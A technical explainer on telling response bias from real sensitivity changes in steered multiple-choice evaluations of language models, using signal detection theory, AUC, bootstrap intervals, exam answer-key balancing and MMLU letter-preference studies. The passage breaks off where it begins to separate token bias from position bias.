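# Separating response bias from real capability change in steered multiple-choice evaluations

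## Sensitivity and response bias in a multiple-choice score

In a multiple-choice evaluation, a language model answers a fixed set of questions by choosing from a few options listed under each. Its accuracy is the share of questions on which its choice matches the answer key. Researchers use these tests to rank models and to study how an intervention affects a single model. An intervention is anything done to the model between two runs of the same test, such as changing the prompt or a sampling setting, training the model further, or steering it (altering its internal state while it runs). A rise in accuracy from 70% before the intervention to 74% after it suggests, at first sight, that the model has become better at the subject.

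A higher score may not mean that the model has become more capable. A model can have a response bias, a tendency to give one response rather than another regardless of which is correct. Suppose a model answers "B" whenever the evidence is thin. An intervention that weakens this tendency will change some doubtful "B" answers to "A", which raises the score on questions where A is correct, even though the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy depends on both this ability and response bias, so their effects can't be separated using accuracy alone.

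Psychologists face the same problem with human judges and address it with signal detection theory, which Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces to 1954 work that grew out of statistical decision theory. The theory describes performance with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well the judge's responses separate two kinds of case, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before giving a particular response. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example close to the steering problem. Hypnotized people sometimes recall more than others do, but they also "recall" more things that never happened. Hypnosis may improve memory, or it may only make people more willing to report memories they are unsure of, and either would increase the number of correct recollections.

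### From logits to an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To mark a lettered test, an evaluator needs only a few of these scores: the prompt ends with something like "Answer:", and the option letter with the largest logit counts as the model's answer. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applied exactly this rule to the letters A, B, C and D. With only two options the whole decision comes down to one number, the logit margin:

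m = logit("A") − logit("B")

The model answers "A" when m is above zero and "B" when it is below. Softmax divides every score by the same total, so the margin also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this difference when asking models, in German, whether a human or an AI had written a text. Each answer word's probability included its spellings with and without a leading space. Laubrock presented every text twice, once with each order of the answer words, and averaged the results to cancel any bias toward the first-named option. The main comparisons excluded conditions in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two answer words, because the margin means little when the model is unlikely to produce either word.

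An evaluator could instead let the model write an answer, but this adds randomness from sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends scoring single-token answers from the next-token probabilities. In a worked example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, this cuts the variance of the score by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. The margin also measures how strongly the model favors its answer. An answer of "A" counts the same toward accuracy whether its margin is 0.1 or 6, but a moderate bias would overturn only the answer with the smaller margin.

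### What steering does to the margin

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token of the prompt. Activation steering changes these activations without changing the model's weights. The evaluator adds a fixed vector to them, or removes their component along it, and lets the computation continue. The vector is often a difference of means, computed by running two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Laubrock built such a vector from AI-written and human-written texts, added it in steps of one to six standard deviations at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, and recorded how far the margin moved.

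Adding any vector of that size disturbs a network somewhat, so a steering result needs a random-direction control, which repeats the test with an arbitrary vector of equal length. Laubrock used a hundred control vectors. Half pointed in random directions within the part of the activation space where the texts varied most, and half were differences between random halves of texts of the same class. The real vector's effect counted as remarkable only if few of the hundred matched it.

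A little algebra shows why steering can so easily produce a bias. Just before the output the margin is roughly a weighted sum of the activations, m = w·h, where h is the vector of activations and w is the output weights for "A" minus those for "B". Add a steering vector v at strength α, and the margin becomes

m = w·h + α(w·v)

The second term does not contain h, so it adds the same bonus to one letter on every question, whichever answer is correct. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers above it may make that bonus vary from question to question. Removing a component has an effect that varies from the start, because the amount removed depends on the activations for that question. Steering can therefore change how well the margins separate the questions by correct answer, or it can only shift every margin by the same amount, and the evaluator has to measure which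 happened.

### Signal detection theory for two options

The theory deals with two kinds of item, which it still calls "signal" and "noise" after its first uses in perception. In a two-option test, let the items whose key is A be the signal items and those whose key is B the noise items, and let "the model answers A" be the response of interest. Two proportions then describe everything the model did:

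- the hit rate H, the share of key-A items on which the model answers "A";
- the false-alarm rate FA, the share of key-B items on which the model answers "A".

If A is the correct answer to a fraction p of the items, accuracy is p·H + (1 − p)(1 − FA). Unlike the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA, accuracy therefore generally depends on p.

To get from the rates to sensitivity and bias, the theory supposes that each item yields some amount of evidence for "A". For a language model that evidence is the margin. Across the key-A items the margins form a bell curve, across the key-B items they form another of equal width centered lower down, and the model answers "A" whenever the margin passes a threshold. Write z(x) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion x of the area to its left, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.10) = −1.28. Then

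d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the answers carry no information about the key. The second, the criterion c, is the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the model is biased against answering "A", and a negative c means that it is biased toward it. The choice of A as the signal is arbitrary, and choosing B would flip the sign of c without changing d′. Inverting the formulas gives H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z.

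When an evaluator reads answers from the margin, the threshold stays at m = 0 and steering shifts the two curves. The arithmetic is the same as if the threshold had moved, because c measures the threshold's position relative to the curves.

Published values of c are not all measured from the same zero point, so comparing them requires checking which convention each one uses. Landy measures c from the center of the noise distribution. In Landy's example, an observer scores 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials, which gives d′ = 1.17 and c = +0.39. Measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal distributions, the same observer has c = −0.20. A reader who mixed the two conventions would mistake this observer's slight bias toward reporting a signal for a bias against it.

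d′ is calculated on the assumption that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ can change as the threshold moves, even though the overlap of the curves stays the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in all three language models tested. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that one pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot reveal this problem. Detecting it requires graded responses, which the margins provide.

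The same two formulas also apply to interventions on language models outside multiple-choice tests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated unsafe requests as the signal and refusal as the response, and tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that told a model to refuse harmful requests and 0.55 under prompts that told it to answer helpfully, and all 13 models had a lower c under the "refuse" prompts. Changes in sensitivity were smaller and less consistent. The prompt family accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, and for 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. The refusal rate on unsafe requests rose under the "refuse" prompts, so someone who looked only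 at that rate might have concluded that the prompts made the models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

### The √2 convention

Psychologists would call a question with two listed answers a two-alternative forced choice task rather than a yes/no task, because the judge sees both answers at once. The textbook formulas for d′ in the two tasks differ by a factor of √2.

The factor of √2 comes from having two pieces of evidence per trial, one for each option. Suppose these are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct option's evidence is higher by d on average. The judge subtracts B's evidence from A's. The difference averages +d when A is correct and −d when B is correct, so the two means are 2d apart. Its standard deviation is √2, so the separation in standard-deviation units is 2d/√2 = √2·d. Landy also shows geometrically that sensitivity in forced choice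 is √2 times the sensitivity to a single option shown alone.

Dividing z(H) − z(FA) by √2 measures how well a model judges one option at a time. The figures below leave it undivided because they describe the test as given. The criterion needs no √2 adjustment in forced choice, and Gallun, in *Question about criterion in 2AFC designs*, quotes the standard textbook by Macmillan and Creelman on this point. Dividing by √2 doesn't change the conclusion of a before-and-after comparison on one test, because it leaves the ratio of the two d′ values the same and shrinks their difference by the same proportion as its standard error. The convention matters when comparing d′ values from different kinds of task.

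Stanislaw and Todorov say that the proportion correct in forced choice measures sensitivity alone if the judge favors none of the alternatives beforehand. Human subjects often break this condition. They have no "yes" option to favor, but Landy notes that they do favor the first or the second interval. A language model that favors a letter breaks the same condition, so multiple-choice tests can still need this analysis despite forced choice's reputation for being free of bias.

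### A worked example

Suppose that before steering, a model takes a two-option test and answers "A" on half of the items whose correct answer is A (H = 0.50) and on a tenth of those whose correct answer is B (FA = 0.10). Then d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c = −½(0 − 1.28) = +0.64. The model distinguishes the two kinds of item fairly well but has a marked bias against answering "A". If the test has equal numbers of each kind, the model's accuracy is 70%.

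Suppose that steering removes only the reluctance, so the criterion goes to 0 and d′ stays at 1.28. The hit rate rises to Φ(0.64) = 0.74, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.26, and accuracy on the balanced key becomes 74%. Now suppose that a different intervention leaves the reluctance in place and raises d′ to 1.9. The hit rate becomes 0.62, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.06, and accuracy on the balanced key becomes 78%.

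| | H | FA | d′ | c | Accuracy, key 50% A | Accuracy, key 80% A | Accuracy, key 20% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | +0.64 | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| Bias removed | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.28 | 0 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Sensitivity raised | 0.62 | 0.06 | 1.90 | +0.64 | 78% | 69% | 88% |

The last two columns show how the effect of steering depends on the answer key. On a test whose answers are 80% A, removing the bias raises the score by 16 points, from 58% to 74%, which would look like a large improvement. On a test whose answers are 20% A, the same intervention on the same model lowers the score by 8 points, because the model's original bias against "A" suited that key. Since the effect of removing the bias changes sign with the key, it cannot be an improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. The real gain in sensitivity raises the score under all three keys,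 by 11, 8 and 6 points.

Response bias can change accuracy even on a balanced key. The shift still raised the score by 4 points there, and a shift the other way, to c = +1.28, would have lowered it to 62% with no loss of sensitivity. Balance does limit how far a change in bias can raise the score. With equal numbers of A and B items, the best possible criterion is the midpoint, where accuracy is Φ(d′/2), or 74% here. Under the equal-width model, then, a model with d′ = 1.28 cannot reach 78% on a balanced test by changing its bias. Bias can raise accuracy much more on the lopsided keys. Landy derives the criterion that an ideal judge would adopt given the odds of each kind of item. For a key that is 80% A and a d′ of 1.28, that criterion is c = −1.08, which gives an accuracy of 83%. A change in bias alone could therefore raise this model's score from 58% to 83% on such a test.

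Removing the bias raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, whereas improving sensitivity at a fixed criterion raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate. Readers can compute d′ and c from any evaluation that reports accuracy separately for key-A and key-B items.

### ROC curves and AUC

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes a model at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies from very strict to very lax. It runs from the bottom left, where the model never answers "A", to the top right, where it always does. If the model has no information about the correct answer, the curve is the diagonal. The more sensitive the model, the further the curve bows toward the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0.

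In the worked example, the points (0.10, 0.50) and (0.26, 0.74) lie on the same curve, and removing the bias moved the model along it. The point (0.06, 0.62) lies on a higher curve, which the model could not have reached through a change of threshold alone.

To draw a curve for human subjects, the experimenter must persuade them to be cautious in one session and bold in another, or collect ratings of their confidence. With a language model, the evaluator can apply different thresholds to the margins already recorded, without running the model again.

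The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen key-A item has a higher margin than a randomly chosen key-B item. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance, and 1 is perfect ordering. For example, suppose three key-A items have margins of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and three key-B items have margins of 0.1, −0.8 and −1.5. The key-A item has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the threshold at zero, the model gets four of the six items right. A crude steering vector might add 0.4 to every margin. The item at −0.3 would then move to +0.1 and become a correct "A", no other answer would change, and the model would get five of the six right. The AUC would still be 8/9, because adding a constant to all the margins does not change their order.

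In this toy case, the d′ computed from the counts changes because the hit rate rose and the false-alarm rate did not. With so few items, a pure shift can by chance move items of only one kind across the decision threshold. The effect fades in large samples, but it is a reason to prefer the AUC of the margins wherever they are available.

Under the equal-width model, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2·z(AUC). In the worked example, the AUC is 0.82 both before steering and after the bias is removed, and 0.91 after the real gain. These values differ from test accuracy because the AUC compares two items with each other, while on the test the model must judge one item at a time. A model with an AUC of 0.82 can therefore score at most 74% on a balanced key.

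Laubrock computed d′ this way, from the AUC of the log-probability difference. This method can measure sensitivity even when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because key-A items may still have higher margins than key-B items when nearly all the margins fall on one side of the threshold. If the key-B items have higher margins overall, d′ is negative. Response bias shifts all the margins equally and so cannot reverse their order. A d′ reliably below zero therefore means that the model has usable information but applies it backward.

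### Rates of 0 and 1

Strong steering often drives a model to answer every item with the same letter, which makes the hit and false-alarm rates both 1 or both 0. An evaluator who has only the answers, without the margins, then cannot calculate sensitivity from these rates, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Two corrections are common. One replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate, and leaves other rates unchanged. The other, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, whether or not a rate is extreme.

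Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules by simulation. Each condition combined a true d′ between 0 and 3, a threshold, and an experiment of 20 to 400 trials, and was run 10,000 times. The log-linear rule was less biased overall and always underestimated d′ on average, whereas the other rule sometimes underestimated it and sometimes overestimated it. When the rates are moderate, the log-linear rule changes d′ little. For the observer with 47 hits and 21 false alarms, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15. Laubrock uses the log-linear rule for the criterion, and Gupta and Tanwisuth use it too.

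Neither rule restores information that the answers no longer contain. In one of Hautus's simulations, the true d′ was 1 and the false-alarm rate was 95%. Under the 1/(2N) rule, the estimates averaged 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. In steering experiments, this bias can look like a loss or a gain of capability. If steering drives a model to answer "A" on all 50 key-A items and all 50 key-B items, the log-linear rule gives both rates as 50.5/51. The estimated d′ is then exactly 0 regardless of how well the model can distinguish the two sets, so steering appears to have destroyed the capability. If instead the unsteered model is stuck on one letter and the steered model uses both, the estimated d′ rises. This looks like a capability gain, but part or all of it may come from the correction. Using more items reduces the problem, and using the AUC of the margins reduces it more.

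### How sure one can be about a change in d′

An estimated change in d′ is of little use without an interval, and the interval has to account for the same items appearing in both runs. A hard item tends to be hard in both, so taking differences item by item cancels much of the variation due to which items were chosen for the test. For mean scores, Miller's formula for the variance of the paired difference subtracts twice the covariance of the two sets of scores from the sum of their variances. If the two sets vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

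The other feature has the opposite effect. Tests often contain related questions, such as the same question with its options reordered or several questions about one passage. Treating these as independent evidence makes the interval too narrow. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

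A bootstrap that resamples whole items handles both at once. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, for which there are formulas, but makes an exception for complicated estimators, and a difference between two values of d′ is surely one. The procedure goes like this:

1. From a test of n items, draw n items at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
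2. For each drawn item, keep everything that belongs to it: its margin or answer before the intervention, its margin or answer after it, and all its reorderings and paraphrases.
3. Compute d′ before, d′ after, and the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Laubrock used 1,000 to 2,000 resamples, keeping each human-written text together with all the AI versions made from it. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which showed each multiple-choice question with its options in rotated positions, resampled whole questions 10,000 times. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used six paraphrases of each question and also resampled whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. Kaplan also ran a null test, which requires only computing time, by asking the unchanged model every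 question twice and checking whether the method reported a change. On one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance.

With few items, the bootstrap becomes unstable, particularly when rates are near 0 or 1. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items, and for one effect the ordinary test gave p = 0.025 while a bootstrap test gave p = 0.18. Almost all resamples agreed on the direction of the effect, but in a few the behavior had nearly vanished, and the extreme standard errors from those resamples made the bootstrap test unreliable.

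When the interval for the change in d′ includes zero, a significant change in c does not show that the intervention affected only bias, though that conclusion is tempting. There may be a real change in d′ that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reading a non-significant difference as no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

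If the model in the worked example answers 200 items, half of them with key A, the test can easily miss a real change in d′. The variance of z(x) for a rate x measured on n items is approximately x(1 − x)/(n·φ²), where φ is the height of the normal curve at z(x). For the shift from c = +0.64 to 0, this gives a standard error of about 0.29 for the change in d′, treating the two runs as independent; pairing them would reduce it somewhat. The 95% interval is then the observed change plus or minus 0.56, and a test of this size would miss a real rise in d′ from 1.28 to 1.9 about half the time. The formula for c includes a factor of one-half, so its standard error is only about 0.14, and the shift of 0.64 is more than four standard errors.

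An equivalence test is the right way to test whether a change is too small to matter. The researcher first sets bounds at the smallest change that would matter in either direction, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual form, which uses two one-sided tests, one against each bound. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test is run at the 5% level.

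The conclusion then depends on the choice of bounds. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule and ask only that researchers state and justify their bounds. Kaplan instead reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval and lets readers decide whether that range is narrow enough. This is useful when nobody has agreed on a bound in advance, but it also lets everyone choose one after seeing the result.

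The bound on the change in d′ can be set from the disputed accuracy gain itself. In the worked example, the score on the balanced key rose from 70% to 74%. If the criterion had stayed at +0.64, a rise in d′ of about 0.28 would have been enough to produce that gain. To show that bias and not sensitivity was responsible, the evaluator must therefore exclude a change in d′ as large as 0.28. With 200 items and an observed change of exactly zero, the 90% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.47, which does not exclude a change that large. Excluding it would take about 560 items.

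## School and college exams: balancing or randomizing the answer key

Examiners dealt with response bias in students long before anyone tested a language model. A student who can't work out an answer may still mark a letter, and if guessing students favor certain letters, their scores depend partly on where the correct answers are. The examiner can set those positions in two ways. In key balancing, the examiner arranges the key so that each position holds the correct answer about equally often in every test. In key randomization, the examiner picks each correct answer's position independently at random and accepts whatever counts result.

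### Middle bias

Students who are guessing prefer the middle options, and question writers prefer to put the correct answer there. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001), in *Guess Where*, report that in single, isolated questions both groups favored middle positions over outer ones by up to 3 or 4 to 1. One of their experiments gave 127 psychology students two questions, on the capitals of Norway and the Netherlands, with the letters A to D printed underneath but no answers beside them, so the students could only choose a position. For 58 of the students, the first question was already marked.

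The preference for middle options is much weaker in real exams. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fall in the two middle positions, compared with 50% if they were spread evenly. Attali and Bar-Hillel looked at wrong answers because the test maker decides where the right answer goes. They also found that questions with the correct answer in the middle were easier and separated strong students from weak ones less well, as expected if guessers tend to pick middle options.

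Wrong answers can also cluster in the middle for another reason. *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2021) examined 110 tests from Chile's university entrance exam, each with 80 five-option questions, and found that the most popular wrong option was most often at C and least often at E. Writers may think of the most plausible wrong answer early and leave the weakest for last. A student who wrongly marks C could then be responding to the content of option C. Popularity is an imperfect measure of plausibility, since a preference for position C would also make the wrong options there popular, but the pattern held when the analysis counted only options that led the next most popular wrong option by at least five percentage points.

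Two kinds of test avoid the ambiguity. The first gives people questions on a subject they know nothing about. In *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion*, such people guessed among five options, with the correct answer placed at random, and chose the middle option, C, 33% of the time instead of the 20% expected by chance. The second kind varies the order of the options. Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017), in *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, analyzed an Iranian university entrance test that 21,642 candidates took in four randomly assigned booklets, which differed only in option positions. Questions became slightly harder as the correct answer moved toward the end, and the middle had no advantage. The largest difference, between the first and last positions, was less than two percentage points on a question that half the candidates answer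 correctly. People clearly prefer the middle, but this affects their answers mainly when they know little about the question.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

The effect of any such preference on a score follows from one identity. Let k be the share of the key at a given position, and let a be the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is at that position. For four options,

accuracy = k_A·a_A + k_B·a_B + k_C·a_C + k_D·a_D

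The two-option formula, p·H + (1 − p)(1 − FA), is the same sum with two terms. A student who marks C throughout gets only the C questions right, so the score is exactly k_C. If writers favored the middle options 3 to 1 and nobody corrected the key, B and C would together be the correct answer to 75% of the questions. If B and C split that share equally, always marking C would score about 37%.

On a balanced key, always answering C scores 25%, the same as guessing at random. A weaker preference for one letter doesn't help either. Suppose a student knows some answers and guesses the rest, marking C for half of the guesses regardless of the correct answer. The student gets more of the questions whose answer is C right and fewer of the others. These effects cancel, so a quarter of the guesses are still correct on average.

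The cancellation fails when the preference overrides partial knowledge, as it did in the two-option example. Suppose a model without any letter preference would answer 60% of questions correctly at every position. A preference for C strong enough to override some of its better-supported choices might raise accuracy to 85% where the key is C and lower it to 45% at the other three positions. The score on a balanced key is (85 + 45 + 45 + 45)/4 = 55%, and removing the preference raises it to 60%. If C makes up 40% of the key and the other letters 20% each, the biased model scores 61%, and removing the preference lowers the score by one point. Balancing the key prevents a letter preference from raising the score, but the preference can still lower it.

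### How a balanced key gives answers away

Testing agencies long treated balancing as a trade secret. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) published the rules that Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation had used until 1999, when it switched to randomization because of their work. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each position had to hold between four and nine correct answers. No position could be correct more than three times in a row, and each had to be correct at least once in any stretch of about a dozen questions. A further guideline asked for a few short runs. Only about 17% of random keys would have met all these requirements.

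The American SAT had no published policy for placing correct answers, so Bar-Hillel and Attali looked for one in the keys of ten real tests, which had 1,280 questions in total. The keys had no runs of four or more identical positions, though a random process would have produced seven or eight. On five-option questions, the correct answer repeated the previous question's position 16% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. All 30 short sections (10 to 15 questions each) used every position at least once, although a random key for ten five-option questions omits a position about half the time. The probability of this happening by chance in all 30 sections was below one in 10,000.

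These regularities help a guesser because, in a balanced key, the answers a student already knows carry information about the ones the student doesn't. If the balance were perfect, a student who knew all the answers but one could deduce the position of the last by counting. Bar-Hillel and Attali turned this into what they call the Underdog strategy:

1. Answer every question you can.
2. Count how often each position appears among those answers.
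3. Give the least frequent position as the answer to everything left over.

They simulated 10,000 students at each of nine levels of knowledge. Students who knew half the answers guessed 27% of the rest correctly, and those who knew 90% guessed 33% correctly, compared with about 20% for blind guessing. More knowledge makes each guess more likely to be right but leaves fewer questions to guess, so the benefit varied little across levels. It was 10 to 16 points on the Verbal SAT, about 1.5 times the estimated effect of coaching. The simulated students were never wrong about what they knew, and a real student's confident mistakes would make the count somewhat less accurate.

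### Balance or chance

Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, call key balancing irrational because randomizing the key was always a better option. They use game theory to treat the test as a game of hide-and-seek, in which the examiner hides the correct answer and the guesser looks for it. The only strategy that an opponent can't exploit in this game is to hide at random. When the key is randomized and each question has four options, every way of guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on average, whether the guesser counts letters, avoids repeats or always marks C. The examiner can also tell students that the key is randomized, whereas balancing protects the test only while students don't know about it.

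Students in real exams show almost no tendency to avoid repeating an answer position, although defenders of balancing have worried that a long run in a random key will make them abandon a correct "B" because they have already marked B five times in a row. Among 551 of the weakest candidates in the Israeli entrance test, who were mostly guessing, 22% of answers repeated the previous position, close to the 25% expected from a random process. Students do avoid repeats when they have nothing else to think about. When Bar-Hillel and Attali told 141 students the position of one correct answer and asked them to guess the next, again with no answers printed, only 12 chose the same position.

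Bar-Hillel and Attali also rearranged two sections of that test so that the first seven correct answers were all B, and found no sign that candidates avoided B. But only 202 candidates took the original quantitative section and 278 the altered one, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of several percentage points in correct answers to a single question. They cite an earlier experiment by Jessell and Sullins, which found 39% correct answers with a balanced key and 35.3% in the worst of six versions with long runs. That difference was not statistically significant, but it leaves some harm possible.

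There are better arguments for balancing. Bar-Hillel and Attali themselves prefer it to leaving the key as the question writers made it, which was the alternative most advocates of balancing had in mind. Balancing also removes an element of luck. In a randomized key for 100 four-option questions, C has about a 15% chance of being the correct answer 30 or more times, in which case always answering C scores at least 30%. The game-theoretic argument shows only that this luck averages out over many exams. But a benchmark for language models may keep one key for years, and if that key happens to have extra Cs, every model that favors C benefits each time it is tested.

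The main objection to balancing mostly doesn't apply there either, because a model that receives each question in a separate prompt has no earlier answers to count and so can't play the Underdog strategy. (It could if the evaluator put a whole section into one prompt.) With separate prompts, an evaluator can get most of the benefit of both balancing and randomizing by shuffling a list with equal numbers of A, B, C and D and assigning the letters to questions in that order. The wrong options need shuffling too, since the most tempting ones may otherwise stay where the writers put them. Even with equal counts, the questions keyed to one letter may be harder than those keyed to another, and the only complete remedy is to present each question with its options in several orders.

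### When a language model writes the test

Developers increasingly use language models to write multiple-choice questions, including benchmark questions, and the model then determines where the correct answer goes. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write questions on five school subjects and on BBC news articles. On the school subjects, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B and C, while almost all of them underused D.

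The imbalance between letters can be far larger than in any published exam. Tang and colleagues add up how far each letter's share of the correct answers lies from 25%, and on the school questions the total for Gemini 3 Pro was 0.66. Half of that total is the amount by which B and C exceeded their combined even share of 50%, so together they held about 83% of the correct answers. A model that always chose the more common of the two would score at least 41% without reading the questions.

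Asking the writing model to spread the correct answers evenly helped, and the larger and reasoning-oriented models complied best. Removing the letters made the imbalance worse by moving more of the correct answers to the first position. By contrast, *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Palmer and Sauer, 2017) found that people who were guessing avoided the outer options less often when the options were labeled with dashes or shapes instead of letters or numbers.

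Tang and colleagues also tried activation steering on the model writing the questions. They took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B had placed the correct answer at A, and built a difference-of-means vector pointing from A to B. Adding it near the end of the question, before the model had written any options, moved the correct answer to B in up to 22% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 8 to 10% of cases, though only three were tested. Sometimes the question changed too. For example, a question about the world's largest desert, with the Sahara at A, became one about the largest continent, with Asia at B. The vector was built only from answer positions but also changed the content, so a steering vector's label is poor evidence of what it does. If the goal is only a fair key, it is simpler to let the model write the questions and then shuffle the options by computer.

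## MMLU: estimating and removing a model's preference for a letter

Exams handle letter preference through the answer key, because an examiner can't measure each student's preference for C and subtract it. An evaluator of language models can ask a model the same question in several altered forms, then use the probabilities it assigns to the answers to estimate its letter preference and divide it out. This correction doesn't change the model, so any rise in accuracy suggests how much an intervention could gain merely by weakening the same preference.

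### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed an early version of this correction in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, a few solved examples followed by a test item and found that its accuracy depended heavily on details of the prompt. With four labeled film reviews as examples, changing only their order could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%.

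Much of this instability came from response bias. GPT-3 favored labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and labels that are common words. On DBPedia, a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues called their remedy contextual calibration:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the test item with something that has no content, such as "N/A".
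2. Read the probability that the model gives to each label.
3. On real items, divide each label's probability by its probability from step 2, and take the label with the largest result.

Given one positive and one negative review as examples, GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for the input "N/A". Contextual calibration divides the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" by 0.618 and 0.382. This is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%, or subtracting 0.48 from every logit margin. The AUC doesn't change, so for a given prompt with two labels, any accuracy that calibration adds comes from shifting the criterion, not from greater sensitivity.

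The correction produced large gains in accuracy. With eight examples, the small GPT-3 rose from 54.0% to 82.0% on the film reviews, which have two labels. With no examples, the largest GPT-3 rose from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. The correction made little difference where the uncorrected model already did well. On film reviews with eight examples, the largest GPT-3 went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

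The weakness of this correction is that its result depends on the choice of content-free input. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% uncorrected, 69.1% when corrected with "the," and 79.4% when corrected with "the man." *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a worse case. When the task is to decide whether one text follows from another, putting "N/A" in both places produces two identical texts, so the model correctly leans toward "entailment." The estimated bias then includes this correct judgment, and dividing it out adds an error. With lettered questions, the evaluator can estimate the bias without an artificial input by moving the same answers from letter to letter.

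### Moving every correct answer to one letter

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran it with the correct answers in their original places and then four more times, with every correct answer moved to A, then B, C and D. Three of their models show the range of results (accuracy in percent):

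| Model | Original key | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer is moved to A, llama-30B outscores gpt-3.5-turbo, although it trails by 14 points on the original key. Averaged over moves to each of the four letters, llama-30B scores 53.4% and gpt-3.5-turbo scores 67.2%. These averages are very close to the original scores, as expected with a nearly balanced key. MMLU's balance therefore hides the letter preference in the overall score but does not remove it.

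The favored letter varies from model to model. Llama-30B chose A on 34.6% of a balanced sample of questions and D on 15.8%, while gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family trained on the same data. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and LLaMA models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose the last. No single correction works for all models, and one estimate may not work for all prompts, since Llama-30B avoided C when the prompt had no examples and favored C when it had five.

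Zheng and colleagues measure the imbalance by computing accuracy separately for questions with each correct letter, then taking the standard deviation across letters, which they call RStd. RStd averaged 12.4 points over the 20 models they tested on MMLU.

### Letter or position

In an ordinary prompt the second option is always labeled B, so a model's preference for B could be token bias, a preference for the letter itself as the next token, or position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list. Zheng and colleagues separated these biases by changing the prompt in two ways.

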